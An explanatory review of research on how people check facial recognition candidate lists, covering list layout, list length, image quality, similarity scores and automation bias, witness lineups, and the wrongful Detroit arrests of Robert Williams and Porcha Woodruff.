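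In the first experiment, 36 students took as long as they liked over each list. They answered correctly for only 45% of adult applicants, 41% of adolescents and 39% of children. In earlier experiments with ten-face arrays, where researchers chose the faces from much smaller collections, people were right about 70% of the time.

Part of the difference came from ageing. The two photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average, while those in the earlier experiments were taken on the same day. But ageing can't explain why people also made so many mistakes when the applicant wasn't on the list. The researchers attributed those errors to the software, which could select other people's faces from an enormous collection.

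An unexpected result supports them. People usually find faces of other races harder to match, but participants in the second experiment did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52%) than with Caucasian ones (48%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more people to choose from when searching for Caucasian lookalikes. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the two sets of faces could have differed in other ways.

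The passport software predates the neural networks that now dominate face recognition. In 2024, Clothier and colleagues tested whether newer software had made the reviewer's job easier. They gave 40 novices candidate lists from an older and a newer algorithm, and the novices misidentified people more often with the newer one. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, the newer lists led to fewer correct picks when the target was present and fewer correct rejections when it was absent.

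Police may still do better with newer software, because a better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often. An experiment that compares only lists that include the target doesn't measure this benefit. Suppose an old algorithm lists the right person in 80% of searches and reviewers find them on 60% of those lists, so the system succeeds in 48% of searches. If a new algorithm lists the right person in 98% of searches, it comes out ahead as long as reviewers find them on at least 49% of those lists. The new algorithm loses this advantage when the person isn't in the gallery, because every face on the list is then wrong and better software picks more convincing ones.

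*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* predicted this problem in 2022. When software misses a genuine match, the cause is often something a person can see, such as a face mask or a bad photograph. But if software set to a strict threshold wrongly matches two people, they probably look alike to humans too. Human reviewers may therefore be better at correcting missed matches than false ones.

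### Longer lists

*Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* (2018) tested lists of different lengths with inexperienced and experienced reviewers. In one experiment, Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. Lists of 100 led to more false alarms, fewer hits, slower answers and less confidence, even among experienced reviewers.

The extra false alarms and the lost hits both fit the earlier calculation for lists of fifty faces. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, so a supervisor might give slow identifications a second check. Telling reviewers to hurry might not help, because the ease of a match probably explains both the speed and the accuracy.

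Police candidate lists can be much longer than 100 faces. The New York Police Department's system returned 200 or more candidates, according to an affidavit from NACDL (2019), an association of US defence lawyers. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Two algorithms searched about 49 million images for a thief seen in poor surveillance footage, and each returned 243 candidates. An analyst chose the ninth face on one list, an expired driving licence photograph of Williams. Neither algorithm listed his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery, and the other list didn't include him at all.

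But a shorter list can leave out the right person. A limit of ten would have excluded the true match for the blurred photograph described earlier, and it would still have included Williams. The best length depends on how often the right person appears low on the list, which depends on the quality of the probe.

### Does experience help?

The second passport experiment compared 48 untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

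| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff checked an average of 60 lists a day and still did no better than untrained people. Among passport staff generally, those who had worked there longer weren't more accurate. The specialists, who had more training and made detailed comparisons, did about 20 percentage points better. They missed true matches as often as everyone else but chose fewer wrong faces. With only seven specialists, the experiment can't show whether training made them better or people with a talent for the work had become specialists.

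Lecture slides by Fitzgerald (2026), *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, present practice more favourably. According to the slides, the 2018 study of list length found error rates of 24% for professionals who made up to ten comparisons a day, 18% for those who made 11 to 50, and 10% for those who made more. But the slides don't identify the task that produced these rates, and an agency may give the most work to its best reviewers. The passport staff also had a heavy caseload, which hadn't made them accurate.

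Choosing people by ability is another option. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students standard face tests and a simulated passport task with four candidates per list. The students repeated the passport task a week later with new faces. Selecting the top scorers from the first day improved accuracy in the second session only modestly. Scores on the standard tests correlated with second-session performance at 0.41 and 0.46, while scores on the first passport task correlated at 0.60. An agency would therefore do better to test applicants on candidate lists than on general face tests.

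Averaging several people's independent judgements improved accuracy further. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, Noyes (2025) also found that professional teams made fewer errors than individual examiners when one of the two faces being compared was masked. A second police reviewer may still not help, especially if they already know whom the first one picked.

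### When the probe is poor

The experiments with passport photographs and the false matches from 2026 all used good images. Merino and colleagues tested what happens when one image is poor. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots, with one photograph in each pair reduced until the eyes were only 5 to 30 pixels apart. They had chosen pairs that would be difficult for software.

| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's average certainty | Software correct |
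|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |

Between 30 and 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell by 15 points but their certainty barely changed. Merino and colleagues describe 36% accuracy as below chance, but participants could also answer "unsure", which apparently counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" because a five-pixel image was useless would have scored zero, so the 36% doesn't mean people did worse than a coin toss.

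At 10 pixels, the software was still right 95% of the time, while people were right about half the time. A police reviewer could therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a match suggested by the software is correct, and might feel fairly sure either way.

Poor probe images affect searches with a score threshold differently from searches without one. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, searched a small gallery of 167 computer-generated faces at a fixed threshold. Blur and low resolution made the software miss more people who were in the gallery, but false matches generally became less common because scores fell for everyone. Without a threshold, the list stays full and only the reviewer is left to deal with the lower quality.

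### Most picks can be wrong even if most decisions are right

The experiments usually include the target on half the lists. In real searches the share may be much lower, and this changes what a reviewer's pick is worth. Let p be the share of lists that include the right person. On those lists, the reviewer finds the right person at rate H and picks a wrong one at rate W. On the other lists, the reviewer picks somebody at rate F. The share of all picks that are correct is then

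pH / (p(H + W) + (1 − p)F).

In the experiment from Rome, H, W and F were 63%, 15% and 28% with the grid. In 1,000 searches where the right person was on 100 of the lists, reviewers with these rates would make 63 correct picks. They would also pick 15 wrong people from those 100 lists and 252 from the other 900. Only 63 of the 330 picks, or 19%, would be correct.

| Lists that include the right person | Correct share of picks, grid | Correct share of picks, one at a time |
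|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 47% |
| 20% | 33% | 23% |
| 10% | 19% | 13% |
| 2% | 4% | 3% |

In this example, the grid is better in every row, but layout matters far less than how often the person being searched for is in the gallery. A force that used the worse layout, with the person in the gallery in 20% of its searches, would have a larger share of correct picks than a force that used the grid, with the person in the gallery in 10%. Police could raise this percentage by running searches only when they have some reason to think the person is in the gallery.

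Real reviewers must be much stricter than the volunteers in Rome. Police Scotland got a match or lead from only about 15 in every 1,000 searches, whereas the volunteers picked somebody from at least 280 in every 1,000 target-absent lists. But most of a strict reviewer's picks can still be wrong. Suppose the right person is on 20 of 1,000 lists, and reviewers find 30% of them and pick a wrong person from only 1% of the other lists. They would make about 6 correct picks and 10 wrong ones. That total of 16 is close to Police Scotland's figure, but reviewers who found 15 of the 20 and never picked a wrong person would come just as close. To tell which kind of reviewers it has, a force needs to find out how many of its leads were right, not just how many there were.

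The percentages in the table would also shift in practice, because people decide differently when matches are rare. The passport researchers cite estimates that about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, so staff would nearly always be right to reject the whole list. They also cite a photo-ID experiment in which people often missed mismatches when these were rare.

### Can software tell when nobody matches?

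A system could help by detecting searches in which the person isn't in the gallery. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tested a way to do this without a score threshold. They ran each probe through ten versions of an algorithm, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If all ten ranked the same person first, they classified the person in the probe as being in the gallery.

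The idea is that every version should rank a true match first, but when there is no true match, different versions should rank different lookalikes first. This mostly happened with sharp probes. In a gallery of 12,926 men with one photograph each, the ten versions ranked an average of 1.0 different people first when the right man was there and 4.3 when he wasn't. With very low-resolution probes, about five pixels from eye to eye, the averages were 3.6 and 5.4, so it was harder to tell whether the right man was in the gallery.

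Pangelinan and colleagues compared this rule with the best possible score threshold, which they chose separately for each gallery and image quality. Police couldn't choose a threshold this way, because it requires knowing in advance which people are in the gallery. When the right man was in the gallery for half the searches, the two methods had almost the same accuracy on very low-resolution probes, 62.9% and 62.8%. The next table applies their results for this gallery to 1,000 searches in which the right man is in the gallery only 100 times.

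| Probe and method | Searches kept when he is in the gallery (of 100) | Searches kept when he isn't (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, all ten agree | 100 | 51 |
| Sharp, best threshold | 100 | 4 |
| Very low resolution, all ten agree | 28 | 17 |
| Very low resolution, best threshold | 63 | 339 |

The threshold is clearly better for sharp probes. For poor ones, agreement rejects nearly all the searches that could not succeed, but it also loses more than half of the true matches that the threshold would have kept. A threshold set in advance for sharp photographs did even worse on poor ones, rejecting more than 98% of the people who were in the gallery.

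Pangelinan and colleagues report that when all ten versions agreed, they had the right person 97% to 100% of the time. That figure must exclude searches for people who weren't in the gallery, because the ten versions also agreed on a wrong man in about 6% of target-absent searches with sharp probes. In the first row of the table, about a third of the searches that pass would lead to an innocent person. A reviewer who heard that ten algorithms agreed might find it very hard to reject that person.

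It is also unclear whether the rule would work in a police gallery. The study's galleries were roughly a thousand times smaller than the largest NIST has tested. A larger gallery might contain one lookalike so close that all ten versions choose the same person, or so many close lookalikes that the versions disagree more often. All the probes showed Black men, and the researchers blurred good photographs instead of using real surveillance images. The Williams case still illustrates why disagreement might be useful. Williams ranked ninth on one list and was missing from the other, so a rule that required both algorithms to rank the same person first wouldn't have put him forward.

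### What this could do to the effect of layout

Naser and colleagues varied only the layout and the similarity scores. No published experiment appears to have varied layout together with the closeness of the lookalikes, list length, the share of lists that contain the target, the reviewer's expertise or probe quality. Any of these could change which layout works best.

Closer lookalikes could make a grid work better if all the candidates share the misleading features. But the grid could work worse if one innocent person resembles the probe much more closely than the rest, because that person could look more convincing next to seven weaker candidates than they would alone.

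Long lists and rare matches could affect one-at-a-time display more than grouped display. If one search in ten includes the right person and each list has fifty faces, a reviewer who judges every face separately must reject about 499 faces for each true match. Reviewers might get so used to rejecting faces that they miss the right one. But even a grid of eight faces needs 31 screens to show a list of 243, so fatigue could affect both displays.

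When a probe image has ten pixels between the eyes, the layout of the candidate list might only affect how willing people are to choose a face, because no layout can restore the detail missing from the image.

Agencies can also use both displays. In the Australian passport workflow that Balsdon and colleagues simulated, reviewers first rated each candidate alone beside the applicant's photograph. They then saw all four candidates together and could change their ratings. This order makes reviewers consider every face before comparing the candidates with each other, but nobody has tested whether it works better than either display alone.

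## Do ranks and similarity scores matter more than layout?

An eyewitness at a properly run lineup gets no hint about which photograph shows the suspect. A reviewer usually gets two hints, because facial recognition software lists the faces in order of similarity and often puts a score beside each one. Psychologists call overreliance on such output automation bias. If the bias is strong, the order and scores could affect decisions more than the layout does.

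Nobody has settled whether ranks and similarity scores matter more than layout. Naser and colleagues varied scores and layout but used ranked lists throughout. Most of the other evidence comes from fingerprint searches and from experiments with single pairs of faces. In those studies, an item's place on the list or a plain verdict of "same" or "different" changed people's decisions more reliably than a number did.

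### The top of a fingerprint list

Fingerprint examiners work with lists much like those from a face search. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System compares a crime scene print with those in a database and lists the most similar ones in order of similarity. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. When the system finds the true match, it usually ranks that print first.

In a study published in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 of these lists, with 15 prints on each, as part of their normal casework. Some lists included the true match, which the researchers had moved to one of four positions between first place and last. In an earlier report on the project, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim reported that the match's position affected examiners' decisions, especially when they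 spent little time on a comparison. The scores of the matching prints had no effect. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even if the true match was further down.

The effect on true matches is good evidence that position matters, because the researchers chose where to put those matches. The wrong identifications are harder to interpret, because descriptions of how the other prints were ordered differ. Stewart and Kukucka describe the whole list as randomly ordered, which would mean the prints at the top were no more similar to the crime-scene print than the rest. But Dror and Wertheim mention moving only the true match. If the other prints stayed in the software's order, those near the top were also the most similar to the crime-scene print, and examiners might have wrongly identified them wherever they appeared.

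These were working examiners, so professional experience didn't remove the effect of position. If face reviewers behave the same way, they will be most likely to miss the right person when a poor probe image pushes that person down the list.

### Random scores and a criminal record

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether information beside a face affects how people judge it. They recruited 149 adults online, nearly all of whom reviewed two sets of three candidates. Each probe came from real surveillance footage, and none of the candidates was the person in it. In one set, the candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each had a short biographical note. The scores and notes were assigned at random.

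| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares count only participants who picked somebody (110 in the set with scores and 84 in the set with notes). Higher scores made faces seem more similar to the probe, but people still spread their picks almost evenly. The note about past crimes had a much smaller effect on ratings, yet the man with that note got about half of all picks.

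The first candidate on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The experiment therefore tested rank and score together, and the order of the faces could explain some or all of the difference in ratings. This also means neither rank nor score had a visible effect on whom people chose. But with only 110 picks, the top candidate's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 43%.

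Scores could also have made people more willing to pick any candidate at all. All three scores were high, and participants might have taken them to mean that every candidate was a likely match. About 74% of participants picked someone from the set with scores and 57% from the set with notes, but the two sets showed different faces, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scores. The experiment needed a group that saw the same faces without scores.

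Notes may not generally be more persuasive than scores. Most participants were White, as were all the men with scores, but all the men with notes were Black. Faces of another race are harder to match, which may have made participants more open to bias. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. That might explain why 22 people picked a man who was supposedly in prison when the crime happened. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that they noticed the prison sentence but not the dates.

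A criminal record could have a different effect in a real search. When the gallery consists of custody photographs, the reviewer knows the police have arrested everyone on the list. This might make all the candidates seem more likely to be guilty, but it wouldn't favour one over another.

### When software gives a verdict

Some systems, such as passport gates, compare just two faces and give a verdict of "same" or "different". Experiments with these verdicts measure how far people follow the software and how often they correct it, but they can't show how people search a list.

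Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who judged whether 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no labels on the pairs. The others saw each pair labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time.

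| Label on the pair | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The labels mainly changed how strong a resemblance people required to accept a pair as a match. A "same" label made them more willing to accept any pair, whether or not the faces matched. The small differences in d′ could have been due to chance, so there was no clear sign that labels distracted people from the faces.

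Labels from a person had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A second police reviewer who knows the first reviewer's choice could therefore be as biased as one who has seen the software's result.

Random labels can't improve accuracy, but Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested verdicts that were usually right. They used a real algorithm's results but reversed a few of its correct answers to see whether people would catch the errors. In their first experiment, volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with the software's verdict on screen. The volunteers knew the software would be right 97.6% of the time.

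With the software's help, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while a group without help stayed at about 75%. But anyone who accepted all the software's verdicts would have scored 97.6%. The volunteers with help made about 14 mistakes each in 84 pairs and the software made two, so they must have overruled at least 12 correct verdicts each on average.

People didn't make up for this by catching the software's errors. When the software labelled a pair wrongly, they were less accurate than without its help, by about 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 15 on pairs showing different people. In a later experiment, the software was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people could judge correctly on their own, and its errors still made people less accurate on those pairs.

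Two follow-up studies examined when people rely on the software. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people, before they used the software, whether they trusted it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The table compares the results with those from Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments.

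| Experiment | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Less accurate software | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Software barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Trust | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Time pressure | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Adding a similarity score to the verdict made no significant difference. Inaccurate software did not make people perform worse, either in that experiment or in a repeat where they knew only that the software would be right on "most" pairs. They may have realized that it was unreliable, perhaps because it was wrong about pairs they found easy.

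### Trust and time pressure

Trust helped people overall, but it made them worse at catching errors. The 130 people who trusted the system typically improved by 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the 30 who didn't. Of the two wrong verdicts each person saw, those who trusted the system corrected an average of 1.06, and those who didn't corrected 1.33.

The average participant in that experiment corrected about 1.1 of the software's two errors but overruled about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts. As a result, people scored 91.3% with the software's help, while the software alone scored 95%.

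Of the 160 participants, 37 did better than the software, and 15 of those got every pair right. The participants who at least equalled the software had scored 86% without help, compared with 79% for everyone else. This supports choosing reviewers by ability, although the test was easier than the researchers had intended.

People gained more from the software when they had less time. On their own, they were less accurate after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, but with the software's verdict they reached 78% after two seconds and 80% after ten. They changed their answers more readily when they were unsure. People who had been guessing switched to agree with a correct verdict on 30% of pairs and with a wrong one on 33%, while those who had felt certain switched on about 7% of pairs in both cases. They showed little ability to tell when the software was right.

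People in this experiment saw the verdict after the faces had disappeared, so they couldn't look again, as a police reviewer usually can. The participants in Rome could look again, but they had only 4.2 seconds per face, and the time pressure may have made them rely more on the scores.

### Should reviewers see ranks and scores?

A system could hide the scores and shuffle the candidates so that reviewers have to judge the faces for themselves. Stewart and Kukucka call this the most cautious approach. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a police fingerprint unit that is considering the same approach, though Gibb and Riemen say it needs further research. The unit's candidate lists already leave out names, and its examiners analyse the crime-scene print before they see any candidate. Otherwise, they might look at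 a candidate's clear print and imagine the same features in the blurred crime-scene print.

The main argument for hiding this information is that a human check is stronger evidence when it is independent. In Howard and colleagues' results, people who saw no label accepted 70% of genuine pairs and 19% of mismatched ones, so their "same" was 3.7 times as likely for a genuine pair. For people who had already seen the label "same", the rates were 72% and 25%. The ratio fell to 2.9, so their agreement with the label was weaker evidence of a match than an independent "same".

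Independent judgements can also be combined afterwards. In a method called fusion, the person and the software each rate a pair separately, and a formula averages the ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate source. Carragher and Hancock point to earlier research in which fusion beat both people and software working alone. If the two sources make independent errors and the formula weights them perfectly, the combined discriminability is

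d′ combined = √(d′ person² + d′ software²).

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, d′ was 1.67 for people alone and 3.96 for the software. The formula gives 4.30 for the two combined, which corresponds to about 98.4% accuracy when half the pairs are genuine. That is less than one percentage point better than the software alone. In the experiment where the software was wrong only about easy pairs, d′ was 2.62 for the software and 1.58 for people. Combining them perfectly would raise accuracy from 90.5% to about 94%, but people who saw the software's verdicts reached only 83%.

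An independent reviewer adds more when the software is less accurate, and when the reviewer and the software make different mistakes. Carragher and Hancock found that people's accuracy correlated only weakly with the software's scores on pairs of photos showing different people (−0.27), and more strongly on pairs showing the same person (0.56). People may therefore notice differences between two strangers that the software misses, although the closest lookalikes tend to fool both.

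The argument for showing ranks and scores is that they contain useful information. With good photographs, the right person is nearly always ranked first. Shuffling a list of fifty would make the reviewer consider about 25 lookalikes, on average, before reaching that person. The experiments with pairs also suggest that people give accurate software too little weight. Hiding the software's decisions would have prevented some mistakes, but participants would also have missed gains of 7 to 14 percentage points.

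Those gains came from software that could return "different", which a list without a threshold can't do. If the right person is on the list in only 10% of searches, a reviewer who always accepted the top candidate would be wrong at least 90% of the time, however good the software. Rank shows which candidate is the most likely match if there is one, but not whether there is one. A score can help reviewers judge whether there is a match, particularly when the probe is sharp. The case for showing scores is therefore better than the case for showing rank, although reviewers who see every score can work out the ranking.

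### Scores when mismatches are rare

The best evidence for showing scores comes from Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, 2024). They gave people 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of them mismatched, because impostors are rare at a real passport desk. Participants judged each pair on their own, then judged it again after seeing the software's answer. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and knew that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. In the other, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests.

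Scores and verdicts improved discriminability by about the same amount, but people who saw scores were less inclined to say "match" and so less likely to miss a mismatch. They also used the scores sensibly, changing their confidence a lot when a score was far from the threshold and much less when it was close. People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by similar amounts whether the software's answer was clear or borderline. Nobody in either experiment scored 100%, although anyone could have by accepting every answer the software gave.

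A similarity score may therefore be safer than a bare verdict, but it isn't necessarily safer than showing nothing. Mueller and colleagues also tested 111 people who never saw the software's answers. This group was more inclined to say "match" than the people who saw scores, which suggests that scores can make people more careful. However, this group had also rated the similarity of every pair beforehand, so the scores weren't the only difference between the groups.

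The benefit also may not carry over to a police search. Most pairs at a passport desk match, so the danger is missing a rare mismatch, whereas nearly every face on a candidate list belongs to the wrong person and the danger is accepting one of them. A score near the threshold might help a reviewer doubt a match, but participants in this study knew the threshold. A reviewer who sees "87%" without knowing the threshold could easily read it as strong support.

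### Revealing the scores later

Stewart and Kukucka suggest revealing the software's output only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, as an alternative to hiding it altogether. Reviewers could then change their minds. This wouldn't prevent automation bias, but a supervisor could see from the record whose judgement had changed and in which direction.

Mueller and colleagues' participants judged each pair before seeing the software's answer for it. Even so, those who saw bare verdicts became more inclined to say "match" in their first judgements, apparently because seeing "match" repeatedly had changed what they expected. The shift appeared within the first 40 pairs. A reviewer who sees the software's scores after every search could likewise learn to expect certain answers, so the decisions they record first wouldn't be fully independent.

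Hiding ranks and scores can't make a reviewer fully independent, because the software has already chosen every face on the list. Telling people to disregard its results may not work. Hua and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people followed on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them.

### How rank and layout could combine

Rank could affect reviewers differently in the two layouts. When a ranked list appears one face at a time, the reviewer sees the top candidate before knowing how many other people in the gallery look almost as similar. A grid shows that candidate alongside the next few, which may reveal that the resemblance is common.

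The same applies to scores. A lone "87%" can look like a judgement about that person. In a grid where the other faces have 86%, 86% and 85%, the reviewer can see that the software barely distinguishes between them. This might be why, in Rome, one-at-a-time display produced more false alarms than the grid only when scores were on screen. Stewart and Kukucka's participants also saw all their candidates on one page, and the scores didn't change whom they picked. But a grid could make things worse if the top candidate is an innocent lookalike with 92% and everyone else is below 75%, because the gap would make that person stand out.

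Ranking could also weaken the caution that one-at-a-time display seems to produce in lineups, because a reviewer who sees the highest-ranked candidate first has less reason to wait for a better match. Shuffling the list would restore that reason. If reviewers had to stop at the first "yes", the top candidate would face the greatest risk of misidentification even without automation bias, as the earlier calculation showed. Trust in the ranking would increase that risk.

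All of this is untested. An experiment could use eight groups, one for each combination of layout (grid or one at a time), order (ranked or shuffled) and scores (visible or hidden). Shuffling would separate the effect of being first from the effect of being the closest lookalike. In Rome, one-at-a-time display went from 7 points fewer false alarms than the grid to 14 points more. If people vary as much as they did there, about 240 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a reversal that large. If scores changed the gap between layouts by only 7 points, the experiment would need more than 2,000 participants.

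## What happens when the chosen candidate is then shown to a witness?

Once a reviewer has chosen a candidate, police may put that person in an ordinary photo lineup and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the same person, both may have made the same mistake for the same reason, even though they appear to have reached their conclusions separately.

Suppose police suspect a man because they found a stolen phone in his car. If he is innocent, any resemblance to the culprit is a coincidence, so a witness with a decent memory has a good chance of rejecting him. A suspect found through a face search was chosen because he resembles the culprit. If he is innocent, the features that led the software and the reviewer to select him may lead the witness to pick him too.

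The fillers add to the problem, because none of them was selected for scoring higher than millions of other faces. In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), written for the lawyers of a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera concluded that he very probably matched the culprit better than any of his fillers did.

An eyewitness can still add information, since they may have seen the culprit up close or from an angle the camera missed. So the lineup has some value as evidence, but less than it appears to.

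### Lookalikes from larger galleries

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, by Genesis Argueta and colleagues at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, appears to report the only experiment on this problem. In the mugshot searches described earlier, the researchers looked for eight Black men in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They then used the lookalikes from those searches as the innocent suspects in six-photo lineups. Each man's lineups had the same five fillers, whichever gallery the suspect came from.

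The participants were 104 Notre Dame students, who each viewed six lineups. Before each lineup, they studied a photograph of the target and sorted eight more into pictures of him and pictures of other people. They couldn't continue until they had sorted them correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw the six lineup photographs one at a time. They had to look at all of them and couldn't go back, but they could switch their choice to a later face.

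| Suspect in the lineup | Lineups | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 102 | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Closest wrong face from 500 | 208 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Closest wrong face from 5,000 | 208 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Closest wrong face from about 24,000 | 104 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students picked the innocent suspect more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery, and the difference from each smaller gallery was statistically significant (p = .004 and p = .007). The rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000 images, so the increase appeared only at the largest size.

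The lookalikes from the largest gallery also stood out more from the fillers. They were picked 2.4 times as often as the average filler, compared with about 1.3 times for lookalikes from the smaller galleries.

Some of the jump may come from differences between the experiment's two phases. Only students in the second phase saw lookalikes from the largest gallery. Those students never saw a lineup that included the right man, and two of their six targets were new. The results for the smaller galleries combine both phases. Filler picks were also highest with the largest gallery, so the second group may have been more willing to choose someone, although that increase could be chance. But the lookalike's share of all picks rose too, from 20% to 32%, which a general willingness to choose shouldn't cause.

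The 104 lineups in the last row also used only six different lookalikes in total. One or two unusually convincing faces could have attracted most of the 21 wrong picks, and the significance tests don't allow for that.

The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On a ten-point scale, students who picked someone had an average confidence of 5.8 with the gallery of 500, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000. Confidence was significantly higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one (p = .012), but not significantly higher than with the smallest (p = .205). These averages also include filler picks, which made up two-thirds of all picks with the largest gallery, so they can't show whether students felt especially sure about the lookalikes.

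Police lineups could be riskier than the ones in this experiment. The participants studied several clear photographs of the culprit a minute before the lineup, which eyewitnesses can rarely do, and police search much larger galleries. The experiment also used the software's top-ranked candidate, whereas a police reviewer picks the candidate who looks most convincing to a human. On the other hand, the participants were students with nothing at stake, who may pick someone from a lineup more readily than real witnesses do.

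### How much a witness's pick adds

The students picked the right man 55% of the time and the lookalike from the largest gallery 20% of the time. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to pick the suspect when he was guilty as when he was innocent.

In the earlier example of reviewers using a grid, only 19% of their picks were correct when one search in ten included the right person. Suppose police put each of those picks in a lineup, and witnesses perform like the Notre Dame students. If a witness picks the suspect, the chance that he is guilty rises from 19% to 39%, so he is still more likely to be innocent. The chance would have risen to about 60% if an innocent suspect had attracted no more picks than the average filler.

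### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff

The man in Kovera's report was Robert Williams, whose case began with a theft from a Shinola store in Detroit in October 2018. The Michigan State Police examiner who ran the search chose him from ninth place in a list of 243 candidates. She explained how she did so in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), taken for Williams's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A search of an FBI database returned no candidates.

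The examiner knew that the other algorithm's list didn't include Williams but did nothing with that information. A colleague reviewed her choice and agreed with it, but saw only her report, not the lists of other candidates. The examiner testified that she meant the result as a lead for police, not as an identification.

Detroit police then showed a six-photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor who hadn't been at the store and knew the thief only from the surveillance video. She kept a still from that video beside her as she looked at the photographs. According to Kovera, she already knew that a face search had produced a suspect, and a detective who knew which photograph showed Williams stayed in the room. She picked Williams after seven minutes.

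Kovera treats the seven minutes as a warning sign because, in eyewitness studies, the cut-off that best separated fast, accurate picks from slow, inaccurate ones never exceeded 36 seconds. But those witnesses were working from memory, and carefully comparing photographs might reasonably take longer. The more serious problem is that the contractor repeated the examiner's task with an image from the same video, so her answer couldn't independently confirm the match. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the ACLU, which helped represent him.

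A face search using gas station video led Detroit police to Porcha Woodruff, and the carjacking victim then picked her from a lineup. Police arrested her for the carjacking in February 2023 while she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail before police admitted their mistake, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

The search had returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff, but the lineup used a picture from an old driving licence. The lineup still wasn't independent of the search, because software had selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the person in the video. In August 2025 a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective, finding that her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

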